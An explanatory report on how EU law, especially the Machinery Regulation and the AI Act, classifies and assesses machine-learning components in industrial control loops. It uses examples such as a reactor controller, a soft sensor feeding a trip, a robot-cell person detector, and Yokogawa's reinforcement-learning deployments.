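# Regulating machine learning components in industrial control loops

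## Control loops, safety systems and the places machine learning enters

An industrial control loop keeps a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or a motor's speed, near a chosen value. It repeatedly measures the quantity and adjusts it, usually without human intervention. Refineries, paper mills and robots all run on such loops, and a large plant may have thousands. Engineers have traditionally specified how each loop should respond to each reading. Some plants now leave part of that work to a *learned component*, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A learned component whose output moves an actuator, or sets a target for one, is a *learned controller*.

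The rules that decide whether anyone may use such equipment mostly predate it. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm. Its standards were developed for logic that engineers specify line by line, test against the specification and then leave unchanged. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that safety arguments traditionally rest on proof that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is always safe, whereas a trained algorithm takes on the characteristics and imperfections of its data. The guide concludes that developers of learned software cannot show compliance in the usual way and will need other safety arguments.

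### One feedback loop

In a chemical reactor, for example, two liquids may react in a stirred steel vessel and give off heat, while cooling water flows through a jacket around it. A sensor in the vessel measures the temperature, say 83 °C. A controller, a small computer in a cabinet, compares this reading with the 80 °C target and uses the 3-degree error to calculate how far to open the cooling valve, which is the actuator. More water flows, and the process (the liquid, the steel and the water together) loses heat faster. A second later the sensor sends the controller a new reading that already reflects some of the valve's effect, and this return path is called feedback.

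The controller in most such loops is a PID controller, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that it adds up:

change in valve opening = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the error. With Kp at 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the 3-degree error opens the valve by 15 points at once. The integral term keeps adding a little while any error remains, which removes the small permanent offset that the proportional term alone would leave. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing and damps the movement. If an engineer sets Kp too high, the reactor's temperature swings up and down, because heat takes minutes to cross the vessel wall and the valve keeps correcting for an earlier temperature.

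Three numbers determine how this controller behaves, and an inspector can read them off a screen. A neural network in its place may have many thousands of parameters, none of which means much by itself.

### Why plants keep two systems

The reaction in this vessel speeds up as it gets hotter. If the reactor loses its cooling, rising heat and a faster reaction reinforce each other in a runaway, which can burst the vessel. A well-designed plant does not rely on the temperature loop alone to prevent this. The *basic control system*, which IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, calls the "basic process control system", runs the process from minute to minute. A separate *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, acts only when conditions become dangerous, bringing the process to a safe state. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen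 and Flehmig (2024) give the example of a pressure vessel in which a pressure measurement feeds a programmable safety controller, whose if-then logic closes a shutdown valve.

A *safety function* is an action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular danger arises, such as stopping the reactant feed when the vessel gets too hot. A *demand* is an occasion when that function has to act. The *safety integrity level*, or SIL, grades how reliable a safety function must be, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the strictest.

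Plants have a safety system separate from the control loop because the control loop often causes the problem. If the thermometer sticks at the target of 80 °C, for example, the controller computes no error and leaves the valve where it is while the real temperature climbs. A shutdown system that used the same thermometer would fail too. Another reason is that engineers retune control loops, change targets and install new software whenever production requires it. They change the safety system rarely and under review, and they keep its logic simple enough to test thoroughly.

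Machines also have safety functions, under standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. A familiar example is a light curtain that stops a press when an arm breaks the beam. The separation between control and safety is often harder to see on a machine than in a refinery, because one cabinet may hold both the motion control and the safety logic.

### Where a learned component can sit

Machine learning can enter this picture at several points, and the harm that a wrong output can do depends heavily on which.

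Some important quantities have no practical sensor. For example, an operator may learn a product's purity only from a laboratory sample every few hours. A learned component can estimate purity continuously from temperatures, pressures and flows that the plant already measures, and engineers call such an estimator a soft sensor. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa included one, named AI Estimation, in the version of its CENTUM control system that it announced on 17 November 2026. It runs on a separate station and displays the weight of each input in the result, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary that AI agents wrote and published without prior human review. A soft sensor does not move equipment itself, but if a control loop uses its estimate as the measured value, a wrong estimate does the same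 damage as the stuck thermometer.

A learned component can also leave the PID controller in place and tune it, choosing new values for Kp, Ki and Kd as conditions change. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that combines PID control with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Gu and colleagues, who work for an industrial software company, tested the combination on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with the delayed effects and conflicting goals of real plants. They present the combination as a way to add to control systems that plant operators already trust, without replacing them.

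Machine learning can also enter through model predictive control. In this long-established method, a program uses a model of the process to predict, say, the next half hour under many candidate sequences of valve moves. It picks the sequence that best meets the control objective within the plant's limits, carries out only the first move, and starts again with fresh measurements. A learned component can supply the model, for instance when a physics-based model would take too long to compute between moves. The optimiser and the limits stay as engineers wrote them, but the limits protect the plant only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

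In the most direct arrangement, the learned controller chooses the actuator command itself. For example, a controller trained by reinforcement learning could run the reactor described above. Every few seconds it would receive the vessel temperature, feed rate and temperature of the incoming water, and output a position for the cooling valve. Its reward in training would have favoured steady temperature and low water use. The plant's safety instrumented system, which has its own thermometer, can stop the feed if the vessel gets too hot.

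Learned components can also detect faults, such as a bearing whose vibration has changed, or people. In a factory robot cell, for example, an industrial arm moves parts at full speed while a camera films the area around it. A model trained on labelled images marks any person in the camera's images, and when it detects someone near the arm, conventional software slows the arm down. The model gives no commands in normal production, but people's safety depends on it because the arm keeps its speed if the model misses someone.

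In 2024, Myklebust and colleagues, discussing mainly process plants, expected safety functions to contain learned components only in rare cases. They saw more scope for these components in supporting work, such as helping engineers classify past failures or find conflicting assumptions in a risk analysis. A camera that detects people does not fit the expectation of rare use well, because engineers have no practical set of if-then rules for recognising a person in an image.

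### Frozen, retrained and continuing learners

Engineers first gather data or build a simulator, and a training algorithm then adjusts the component's parameters until its outputs are good enough on data set aside for testing. Myklebust and colleagues list "indirect implementation of specification" among the resulting difficulties. Engineers have to convey the required behaviour through examples or a reward instead of writing it into the software. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop Yokogawa's learned controller, said that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward function.

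Approval depends heavily on what happens to a model's parameters afterwards. In a *frozen model*, they stay as they were at approval unless someone installs a new version. The output still varies with every measurement, but the same inputs and internal state normally give the same result, and the plant runs the same software that engineers tested. Many operators retrain the model on recent data every few months, test the new version, and then install it. This produces a series of frozen models, and someone can review the test results and reject each new version before it is installed.

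A *continuing learner* keeps changing its own parameters in service, so the running software begins to differ from the tested software soon after start-up. It can adapt to changes in the plant without an engineer present, but it can also adapt to a faulty sensor's readings for a week and perform worse afterwards.

A product that uses reinforcement learning may or may not keep learning in operation, because the term describes how training works, and training can end before the controller controls a real valve. In Yokogawa's procedure, the algorithm learns on a simulator, and engineers evaluate and refine the resulting control model before use. Staff at one plant that uses it talk about a current model and a new one under construction, and about going back to the current one if the new one performs poorly. People handle frozen models this way, although Yokogawa's own material also calls the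 controller "self-learning".

### How a good model goes stale

Freezing a model keeps the software from changing, but the plant can still change. *Drift* is the loss of fit between a component and its plant over time, and it can come from changes in the plant, the inputs or the component itself.

Statisticians distinguish two forms of drift. Data drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the component's inputs x, so that the component meets situations that were rare or absent in training. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between the inputs and the correct output y, so that an output that used to be correct for a given input no longer is. In practice, people use these terms loosely. Myklebust and colleagues give a new camera with a different resolution as an example of concept drift, but under these definitions it is mainly data drift, because the images change while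 a person in them should still be labelled a person. A requirement about drift should therefore define the term.

As equipment ages, it causes concept drift too gradual to see from one day to the next. Minerals from the cooling water settle on the reactor's jacket and insulate it, until a valve opening of 40% removes only as much heat as 30% did when the training data were recorded. Valves also wear, and sensors lose calibration.

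Other changes happen suddenly. A new supplier's feedstock may react a little faster. In the robot cell, low winter sun may come through a skylight for the first time since the cameras were installed, or the company may issue work jackets in a colour that rarely appeared in the training images.

A learned controller shapes the data that engineers later use to retrain it, an effect that is easy to miss. If it holds a reactor between 79.8 and 80.2 °C for a year, that year's log contains almost nothing about 90 °C, where good control would matter most. The log can also mislead engineers about cause and effect. The controller opens the cooling valve when the vessel warms up, so wide-open valves and high temperatures appear together in the records, and a carelessly trained model may learn that cooling water heats the reactor. Control engineers have long known this as the problem of closed-loop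 identification. They usually introduce small, deliberate disturbances so that they can distinguish the valve's effect on temperature from the controller's response to temperature, though a plant manager may object to this.

### What plants have installed

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR and, from April 2022, to ENEOS Materials. It separates butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady while the column uses as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Neither PID loops nor the plant's more advanced controls could control two of the valves, so operators adjusted them by hand.

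Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story, describes how a project that began in August 2020 changed that. Engineers built a simulator of the column and used it to train a controller with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that the company and the Nara institute jointly developed in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022). Operators then typed the valve positions the controller proposed into the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and screens that runs a plant. The controller moved the valves itself only after that stage, for 35 days from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

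Formal adoption followed on 30 March 2023, after nearly a year of operation in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% is not a saving on the column's whole energy use.

The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, however, a new, more stable version with changes based on operating data started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old model would have coped and the engineers improved it anyway. But in that case the year's good results came largely from the new version, so they are weaker evidence that a frozen model keeps working after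 its plant changes.

The Yokkaichi staff said that the plant had safety instrumentation and that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". Safety instrumentation acts even if nobody has noticed a problem, whereas stopping the AI requires an operator who has noticed one and feels free to act. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

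A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced on 29 October 2025 that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where an amine solution washes acid gases out of natural gas and steam then regenerates the solution. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%, with the detailed evaluation still under way. To ensure safety, Yokogawa first trained the agents on a plant simulator and evaluated their reliability and validity. Engineers then integrated them with the CENTUM VP production control system "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant". A gas plant of this kind would normally also have a separate safety instrumented system, but the announcement does not name one.

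CENTUM R7.02, on sale since 19 November 2026, makes this kind of project available as a standard product. Le Fil IA describes the learned controller as a block inside the field control station, the device that already executes a plant's PID loops, and operators follow it on the same screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Engineers at a plant that upgrades could add a learned controller to the basic control system without a separate integration project, and so without the review that such a project tends to prompt.

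All these savings figures come from the vendor and its customers. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, university researchers Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report that their controller ran stably on a real industrial heating network but fell significantly short of its performance in simulation. The difficulties they analyse include sensors that show only part of the system's state, the design of the reward, and differences between the simulator and the real network. Yokogawa also trains on simulators, and its results at Yokkaichi suggest that the gap between simulation and reality can be small enough for useful work on one well-understood column. The detailed evaluation will have to establish whether this is also true at Fadhili.

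Some companies use machine learning without closing the loop. Evonik described in November 2026 how its Oxeno business uses trained models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium for tasks that include separating 1-butene from similar molecules, which is similar to the task at Yokkaichi. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states with a physical model, checked that model against plant data, and trained fast approximations of it. The software recommends an operating point within seconds and shows it on a dashboard, but no valve moves in response unless an operator agrees. Specific steam consumption fell by about 6% in the first applications.

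### How a product reaches the European market

Much of the European Union's control over such equipment comes before sale. A manufacturer whose product falls under EU laws that provide for CE marking must check it against them, compile technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and put the letters CE on the product. For many products the manufacturer does this without outside involvement, but for certain categories the law requires a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The laws state their safety requirements in broad terms, so manufacturers rely on *harmonised standards*, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. A manufacturer may prove compliance some other way, but must then supply the argument as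 well as the evidence. Few such standards exist for learned components. Myklebust and colleagues sketch the route from an international technical report, through a specification with actual requirements, to a European standard and its citation in the Official Journal. The technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, came out in 2024 and gives information without setting requirements.

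## Deciding whether a learned component is safety-related

A manufacturer first decides whether a learned component is safety-related, because most later duties depend on the answer. Two EU laws define *safety component* differently, and engineers use a third test, based on the plant's hazard analysis. All three tests give the same result for an obvious protective device such as a light curtain, but they can give different results for a trained controller.

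### The Machinery Regulation: protective purpose and separate sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers machines and certain related products. Article 3(4) defines a safety function as one that serves "a protective measure designed to eliminate" a risk, or to reduce it where elimination is impossible, and whose failure could increase that risk.

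A safety component, which can be hardware or software, must meet all four conditions in Article 3(3). Its maker must have designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. It must be "independently placed on the market", meaning supplied separately from the machine. The machine must also be able to run without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

These conditions exclude some components that would worry an engineer. A learned controller that drives a machine's axes is not a safety component, however much harm a wrong output could do, because it has no protective purpose. A person detector that a robot builder trains and sells only inside complete robot cells does perform a safety function, but it is not a safety component because the builder does not sell it separately. This second gap matters less than it seems, since the builder must still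 make the whole cell safe and the Regulation's rules on third-party assessment cover built-in systems under a separate heading.

The Regulation's main definition of machinery covers assemblies with a drive system and linked parts, at least one of which moves. The reactor's stirrer and its motor fit this definition, but the vessel, jacket and cooling pipes on their own do not. Other EU laws, such as the one on pressure equipment, may cover those parts instead.

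### The AI Act: intended purpose or consequence of failure

Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the definition in July 2026. A component can meet it in either of two ways.

One way a component can be safety-related is by fulfilling a safety function. Under the amendment, a component does so if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops and markets a system, determines that purpose.

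Under the AI Act, a part is also a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever the provider intended. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the Act does not require the part to be sold separately, and it counts damage to property.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which determines which AI systems are high-risk. Two of them concern what counts as a safety component. Under Article 6(1a), systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and a few similar purposes are not safety components. But under Article 6(1b), any AI system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" is a safety component, even if Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude it. A company that wants to rely on the exclusion therefore has to examine what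 happens when its system fails.

Recital 7 of the amendment says that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The amendment barely narrows the definition for controllers on hazardous equipment. It clarifies the purpose branch, which covered few of these controllers anyway, and leaves the failure branch almost unchanged.

Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, which leaves a gap. Suppose an optimiser runs a furnace in a sealed, unoccupied building, and its failure could wreck the furnace but hurt nobody. The optimiser falls under the failure branch of Article 3(14), but Article 6(1a) may exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion. The provider could argue that the exclusion is the more specific rule. An authority could reply that control of a furnace that can destroy itself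 is not a "non-safety related" aspect. During the negotiations, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606300299*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed removing property from the definition to match the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and Council kept it in Article 3(14), which favours the authority's reading but does not explain why Article 6(1b) omits property.

An AI system that is a safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product also belongs to a category that requires third-party assessment. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but this test, in Article 6(1), still applies to robot cells. The Commission must write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation.

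### How the Commission reads the two branches

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, before the amendment, and quotes the old Article 3(14). It remains useful because it explains "safety function" in nearly the same words that the legislators adopted in July. The Commission also treats the AI Act's definition as independent of the definitions in laws on particular products, so software that falls outside the Machinery Regulation's definition may still meet the AI Act's.

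The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the accompanying chapter on general principles, states that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that adoption was due by the end of 2026. There was no sign of a final version by early December, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of the national representatives' meeting on 18 November, does not mention one.

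The draft's most useful example for process control is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is energy efficiency, so it has no safety function, but the European Commission still classes it as a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the system could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. The draft contrasts this with software that learns a household's habits and schedules the heating. If that software fails, the house is cold or the bill is high, which the Commission does not count as endangerment.

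The first system is a good warning because its optimiser saves money by moving the burner towards a dangerous condition. Air beyond what the flame needs carries heat up the flue, so the optimiser saves gas by reducing it, but with too little air the gas burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide. The reactor controller's training similarly rewarded low water use, although too little cooling water can start a runaway reaction.

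Besides crashes and wrong answers, the Commission's list of malfunctions includes late outputs, loss of availability, and "performance instability or drift". A frozen model can therefore malfunction in the legal sense while its software runs exactly as delivered. For example, mineral deposits can build up on the reactor's jacket until the model's valve positions give too little cooling. A provider that classifies a controller before sale has to consider how it might behave years later in an aged plant. The provider need not count every imaginable failure, because the draft requires failure to be more than "a theoretical possibility".

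The purpose branch is also broad under the draft. The draft's examples of safety functions include supervising another system that performs a safety function, and detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone. A learned bearing monitor could qualify, even if it only recommends maintenance, on a machine where a seized shaft would throw fragments. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of German chambers of commerce, objects to this breadth. It wants the guidelines to exclude predictive maintenance, decision support and other tools that remain under meaningful human oversight, and to define "malfunctioning" more clearly.

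In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could take a forklift AI that brakes before an imminent collision out of the high-risk category. The current definition clearly covers this system, because its purpose is to prevent collisions with people. Their warning is better founded for functions that a vendor can describe as help for the driver, such as lane assistance in a car, which is the Commission's example. A provider may present lane assistance as a way to improve the driving experience, and the definition then covers it only because its failure would endanger people.

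### The hazard analysis

Engineers can answer the question without any legal definition. In a hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant and records, for each danger, what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards would prevent the harm. For the reactor, one entry might read as follows:

- **Cause:** the controller closes the cooling valve during the reaction.
- **Consequence:** the temperature runs away and the vessel bursts.
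- **Safeguard:** a high-temperature trip stops the feed.

A *trip* is an automatic shutdown that occurs when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

In a hazard analysis, the team can list a learned component as a safeguard or as a cause. If the team credits the component with reducing the risk, it performs a safety function and must be as reliable as the analysis assumes. If the team lists its failure as a cause, other equipment has to protect people from that failure, and the more often the component is expected to fail, the more reliable that equipment must be. Engineers usually reserve "safety-related" for components credited with reducing risk, but they still need to know the causes to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

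The AI Act's two branches correspond roughly to these two entries, while the Machinery Regulation's definition corresponds only to the safeguard. The match is imperfect because a provider states its product's purpose before sale, often without knowing the plant, and the hazard analysis team, which does know the plant, may give the product a job that the provider never intended.

### Four components under the three tests

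The reactor controller has no protective purpose, so it is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, even if the stirred vessel counts as machinery. It also falls outside the purpose branch of the AI Act's definition. However, its failure could start a runaway, so it falls within the failure branch unless the assessment can take the separate trip into account. The hazard analysis lists the controller as a cause of runaway and gives it no credit as a safeguard.

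**A learned estimate feeding a trip** is more serious, although the software may look more modest. Suppose that unreacted material can build up in the vessel and no practical sensor measures it. A soft sensor estimates the amount from temperatures and flows, and the safety instrumented system stops the feed when the estimate exceeds a limit. The estimator doesn't move any valves, but the trip depends on it entirely and won't stop the feed if the estimate wrongly stays below the limit.

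The hazard analysis credits the trip and therefore the estimate. Under the AI Act, an estimator sold for this job has a safety purpose. The draft guidelines describe a similar case, an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. If the vendor instead sold the estimator for monitoring product quality and the plant's engineers later connected it to the trip, the failure branch applies to that use, even if the vendor's brochure doesn't mention safety. The engineers should also check whether the cooling controller uses the same estimate, because a wrong estimate can then both cause the runaway and keep the trip from activating.

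The robot cell's person detector is there to reduce the risk of injury, so it counts as a risk reduction measure in the hazard analysis. It meets both branches of the AI Act's test, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical example, computer vision that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or a lower speed. Under the Machinery Regulation, the detector is a safety component if a camera company sells it separately, but a built-in safety function of the machine if a robot builder supplies the same model only inside its own cell.

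A pure energy scheduler decides when a plant should run flexible jobs, such as grinding or filling a cold store, to use cheap electricity. It proposes start times, and the ordinary control system starts each job only when conditions allow. A bad schedule wastes money, but the scheduler is not safety-related under any of the three tests.

The last result holds only if the scheduler is "pure". If it can also delay the pumps that supply the reactor's cooling water, a bad schedule can cut off cooling during a reaction. The scheduler then belongs in the same category as the reactor controller, even if its screen, name and most of its code are unchanged.

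| Component | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor controller | Not a safety component | Safety component by consequence of failure, unless the trip counts in its favour | Cause of danger, no credit |
| Estimate feeding a trip | Safety function if it protects machinery; safety component only if also sold separately | Safety component | Credited as part of the trip |
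| Person detector | Safety function; safety component only if sold separately | Safety component | Credited |
| Pure energy scheduler | Not a safety component | Not a safety component | Neither credited nor a cause |

The most important difference between the two approaches concerns the reactor controller. A company that applied only the Machinery Regulation's definition would find nothing to classify, even though the hazard analysis would show that the controller can start the worst accident in the plant.

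### Whether other safeguards count

Whether the reactor controller is safety-related under the AI Act depends on whether its failure endangers people even when a separate trip could prevent the harm. If the controller shuts the cooling valve, for example, the trip may stop the feed in time. The legislators left open whether to assume that the trip works. The Act uses "endangers" in one article and "would endanger" in another, and the Commission's draft also uses "could endanger", but none of these wordings settles the question.

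There is a good case for ignoring the trip. The definition concerns the component's failure and does not mention other protection. The European Commission describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard", which may occur when a product enters an unsafe state, and a reactor hot enough to need its trip has arguably entered one already. Even a trip that meets SIL 2, the second of the four reliability grades, may fail on up to one demand in a hundred, and maintenance staff sometimes bypass trips. Counting the trip would also be circular, because engineers decide how good a safeguard must be by first considering what would happen without it. If the company could then cite the safeguard as proof that the controller was harmless, it could stop examining the controller whose failures made the safeguard necessary.

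Those who would count the trip can find equally direct support in the draft. It treats the gas optimiser as a safety component only if the appliance's design allows its failure to lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire, which suggests that an optimiser in an appliance with an independent cut-off could be classified differently. The Commission says that failure must lead to danger "in the product context", and lists system architecture among the main evidence. An assessor who ignored all other safeguards would have much less reason to consider the architecture. The purpose of the July amendment also supports counting safeguards. Almost any controller on hazardous equipment looks dangerous without them, so if they were ignored, Article 6(1a) would exclude very little automation in the process industry. Counting safeguards would also reward companies for putting simple, independent protection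 around a learned controller, which most safety engineers would want them to do.

The phrase "in the product context" suggests a workable compromise. A provider could count protection only if it is part of the same product, works independently of the learned component, and cannot easily be removed by the user. A boiler maker could rely on a flame cut-off inside its own boiler, but a software company selling a reactor controller to many plants could not rely on the plants' own trips. This reading fits the draft's examples better than either extreme, though neither the Act nor the draft states it. Until the Commission or the Court settles the point, a cautious provider would classify the reactor controller as a safety component and record separately how far the trip reduces the risk.

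Human oversight raises the same difficulty. Evonik's software only recommends an operating point to an operator, and DIHK holds that such tools should generally stay outside the high-risk category. That is reasonable if the operator has the time and knowledge to reject a bad recommendation, but much less convincing if the operator has got used to clicking "accept" after a year of only good recommendations. Anyone who counts the operator as a safeguard in a safety analysis should justify that credit as carefully as they would for a trip.

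### The label "optimisation"

A common mistake is to classify a component by how its vendor describes it. For example, a company might read in a brochure that a component reduces energy use, find "performance optimisation" in Article 6(1a), and conclude that the component cannot be a safety component. The company would be overlooking the words "solely" and "non-safety related" in the same sentence, as well as all of Article 6(1b).

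The label "energy optimisation" doesn't show whether a controller is safety-related. Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi fits that label because its best-known result is lower steam use, but it moved two valves on a column full of butadiene, which is flammable. Whether a wrong valve position there could hurt anyone depends on the column, its relief valves and its trips.

Not every piece of AI inside a regulated machine is a safety component. Under Recital 7, being part of such a product does not in itself give a system a safety function for the purpose branch of the definition. A model that predicts when a packaging machine will need more cardboard can fall outside the definition if a wrong prediction only stops the line.

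To avoid both mistakes, engineers can start from the component's outputs. For the reactor controller, they would list every actuator and target that it can change, then assume the worst value at the worst moment, such as a closed cooling valve when the reaction is fastest. They would do the same for an output that freezes, arrives late, or drifts by a few per cent over several months. Drift needs particular attention because each reading may look normal to an operator. If any of these failures can lead to injury, the component is safety-related, whatever its label. If none can, the company has a documented reason to use Article 6(1a), and it should repeat the analysis whenever someone connects the component to another valve.

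## The Machinery Regulation: self-evolving behaviour and third-party assessment

Because the person detector in the robot cell performs a safety function, its maker must check whether it may assess the detector in-house or must use a notified body. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, sets the rules for machinery in the EU.

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Article 25 still lets manufacturers assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to that kind of product and cover all the relevant safety requirements. A notified body must assess Part A products, whatever standards the manufacturer follows. The last two of the six items in Part A concern machine learning.

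### Items 5 and 6 of Annex I

Safety components are parts that perform a safety function and are sold separately. Item 5 covers those "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems that fit the same description, if those systems "have not been placed independently on the market". It applies "in respect only of those systems", so it does not cover the rest of the machine.

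A camera company that sells its person detector separately therefore has to check item 5, and a robot builder that trains a detector and sells it only inside its own cells has to check item 6. Both items require a safety function, so neither covers the reactor's cooling controller or a learned controller that only drives a machine's axes.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have put all software that ensures safety functions, including AI, on the list for third-party assessment, along with machinery containing such AI. The Commission was concerned that software updates could change a machine's behaviour after sale, and that manufacturers might be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully beforehand. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the entries and gave their reasons in recital 54. The old list was based on the dangers of a machine's use or its critical protective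 role. Systems with self-evolving behaviour belong on the new list, they wrote, because of characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity".

The term "self-evolving" was in the Council's negotiating mandate. In September 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2022) urged governments to keep that wording because it defined AI more precisely than Parliament's version, although many unions still preferred the Commission's original. The final text follows the mandate almost word for word and does not define "self-evolving".

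Under Article 6, the Commission may move a category from Part A of the list to Part B. Its grounds for keeping a risky category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain risk assessment methods. Both currently apply to learned safety functions.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

"Self-evolving behaviour" can be read narrowly to cover only models that keep learning after deployment, or broadly to include frozen models as well, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the vast majority of deployed models are frozen. The narrow reading would therefore leave most learned safety functions outside items 5 and 6.

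The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because a frozen model does not evolve by itself. The broad reading also makes part of the phrase redundant. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "using machine learning approaches".

The safety requirements in Annex III support the view that a frozen model is not self-evolving. Manufacturers must consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model will not evolve in this way. Recital 32 treats future software updates separately, which suggests that the legislators did not regard an update as evolution.

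Supporters of the broad reading can use the drafting history to explain the redundancy. The Council's wording replaced a proposal that covered all safety software, so "self-evolving" may only describe what distinguishes machine learning from ordinary code. ETUC read the phrase that way in 2022, as a definition of AI. The legislators could also have taken wording from the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which referred expressly to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, but they did not use it in Annex I.

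Recital 55 can be cited on either side of the question of whether a frozen neural network needs third-party assessment. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Conventional code meets both conditions, and a model that keeps learning in use meets neither. A frozen network meets the first because it can no longer learn, but arguably not the second, because no engineer programmed its rules for recognising a person. The words "fully or partially" before "self-evolving behaviour" do little to settle the question. They could refer to a model that evolved only in training, or to a detector whose network is fixed while one threshold adapts to the lighting.

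The best technical argument for the narrow reading is that only a frozen detector remains the software that engineers tested before sale. The maker of a detector that keeps learning also has to guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while acquiring a new one. Intertek acknowledges these differences but still prefers the broad reading. It argues that a trained model responds to new patterns, and that the resulting unpredictability comes from learning itself, whenever the learning took place.

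The Danish Technological Institute (DTI), whose certification arm Dancert is a notified body, has adopted a similar working definition. Its *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* defines self-evolving behaviour as software that uses machine learning and "operates on the basis of generalisations derived from data", regardless of whether the training happens before or during operation.

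That definition sets no obvious lower limit on how simple a system can be. Suppose a machine stops when its bearing temperature, estimated from a straight line that a program fitted to test data, passes 90 °C. The line generalises from data, and many textbooks would call the fitting machine learning. But few of the concerns in recital 54 apply to it, because it has only two coefficients and an engineer can check both by hand.

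The narrow reading also has a boundary problem. Suppose the camera company's server retrains the detector every night on images from customers' cells and sends out new parameters each morning. The model in the cell never changes itself, although the cell's behaviour may change daily. Under the narrow reading, the company might avoid item 5 by having an employee click "approve" before each release.

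The purpose of items 5 and 6 supports the broad reading more clearly than their wording supports the narrow one. A frozen network depends on its data, is as opaque as one that is still learning, and may be just as autonomous. Its connectivity depends on how the builder has wired the machine. The narrow reading would also leave the items with very little to cover, because few companies would want to sell a safety function that rewrites itself. However, legislators may have good reason to regulate a rare and dangerous product before it becomes common. They also wrote in recital 55 that the rules on third-party assessment should "only" apply to self-evolving systems, and such assessment is a real cost in a sector where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized.

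### Who takes which side, and the missing chapter of the Guide

Intertek and DTI both sell assessments, so they gain from a broad reading. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) does not have that interest, but it wrote in November 2025 that a notified body must assess a machine when AI forms part of a safety function, and that Annex I is clear on this. The narrow reading seems to have no equally prominent advocate.

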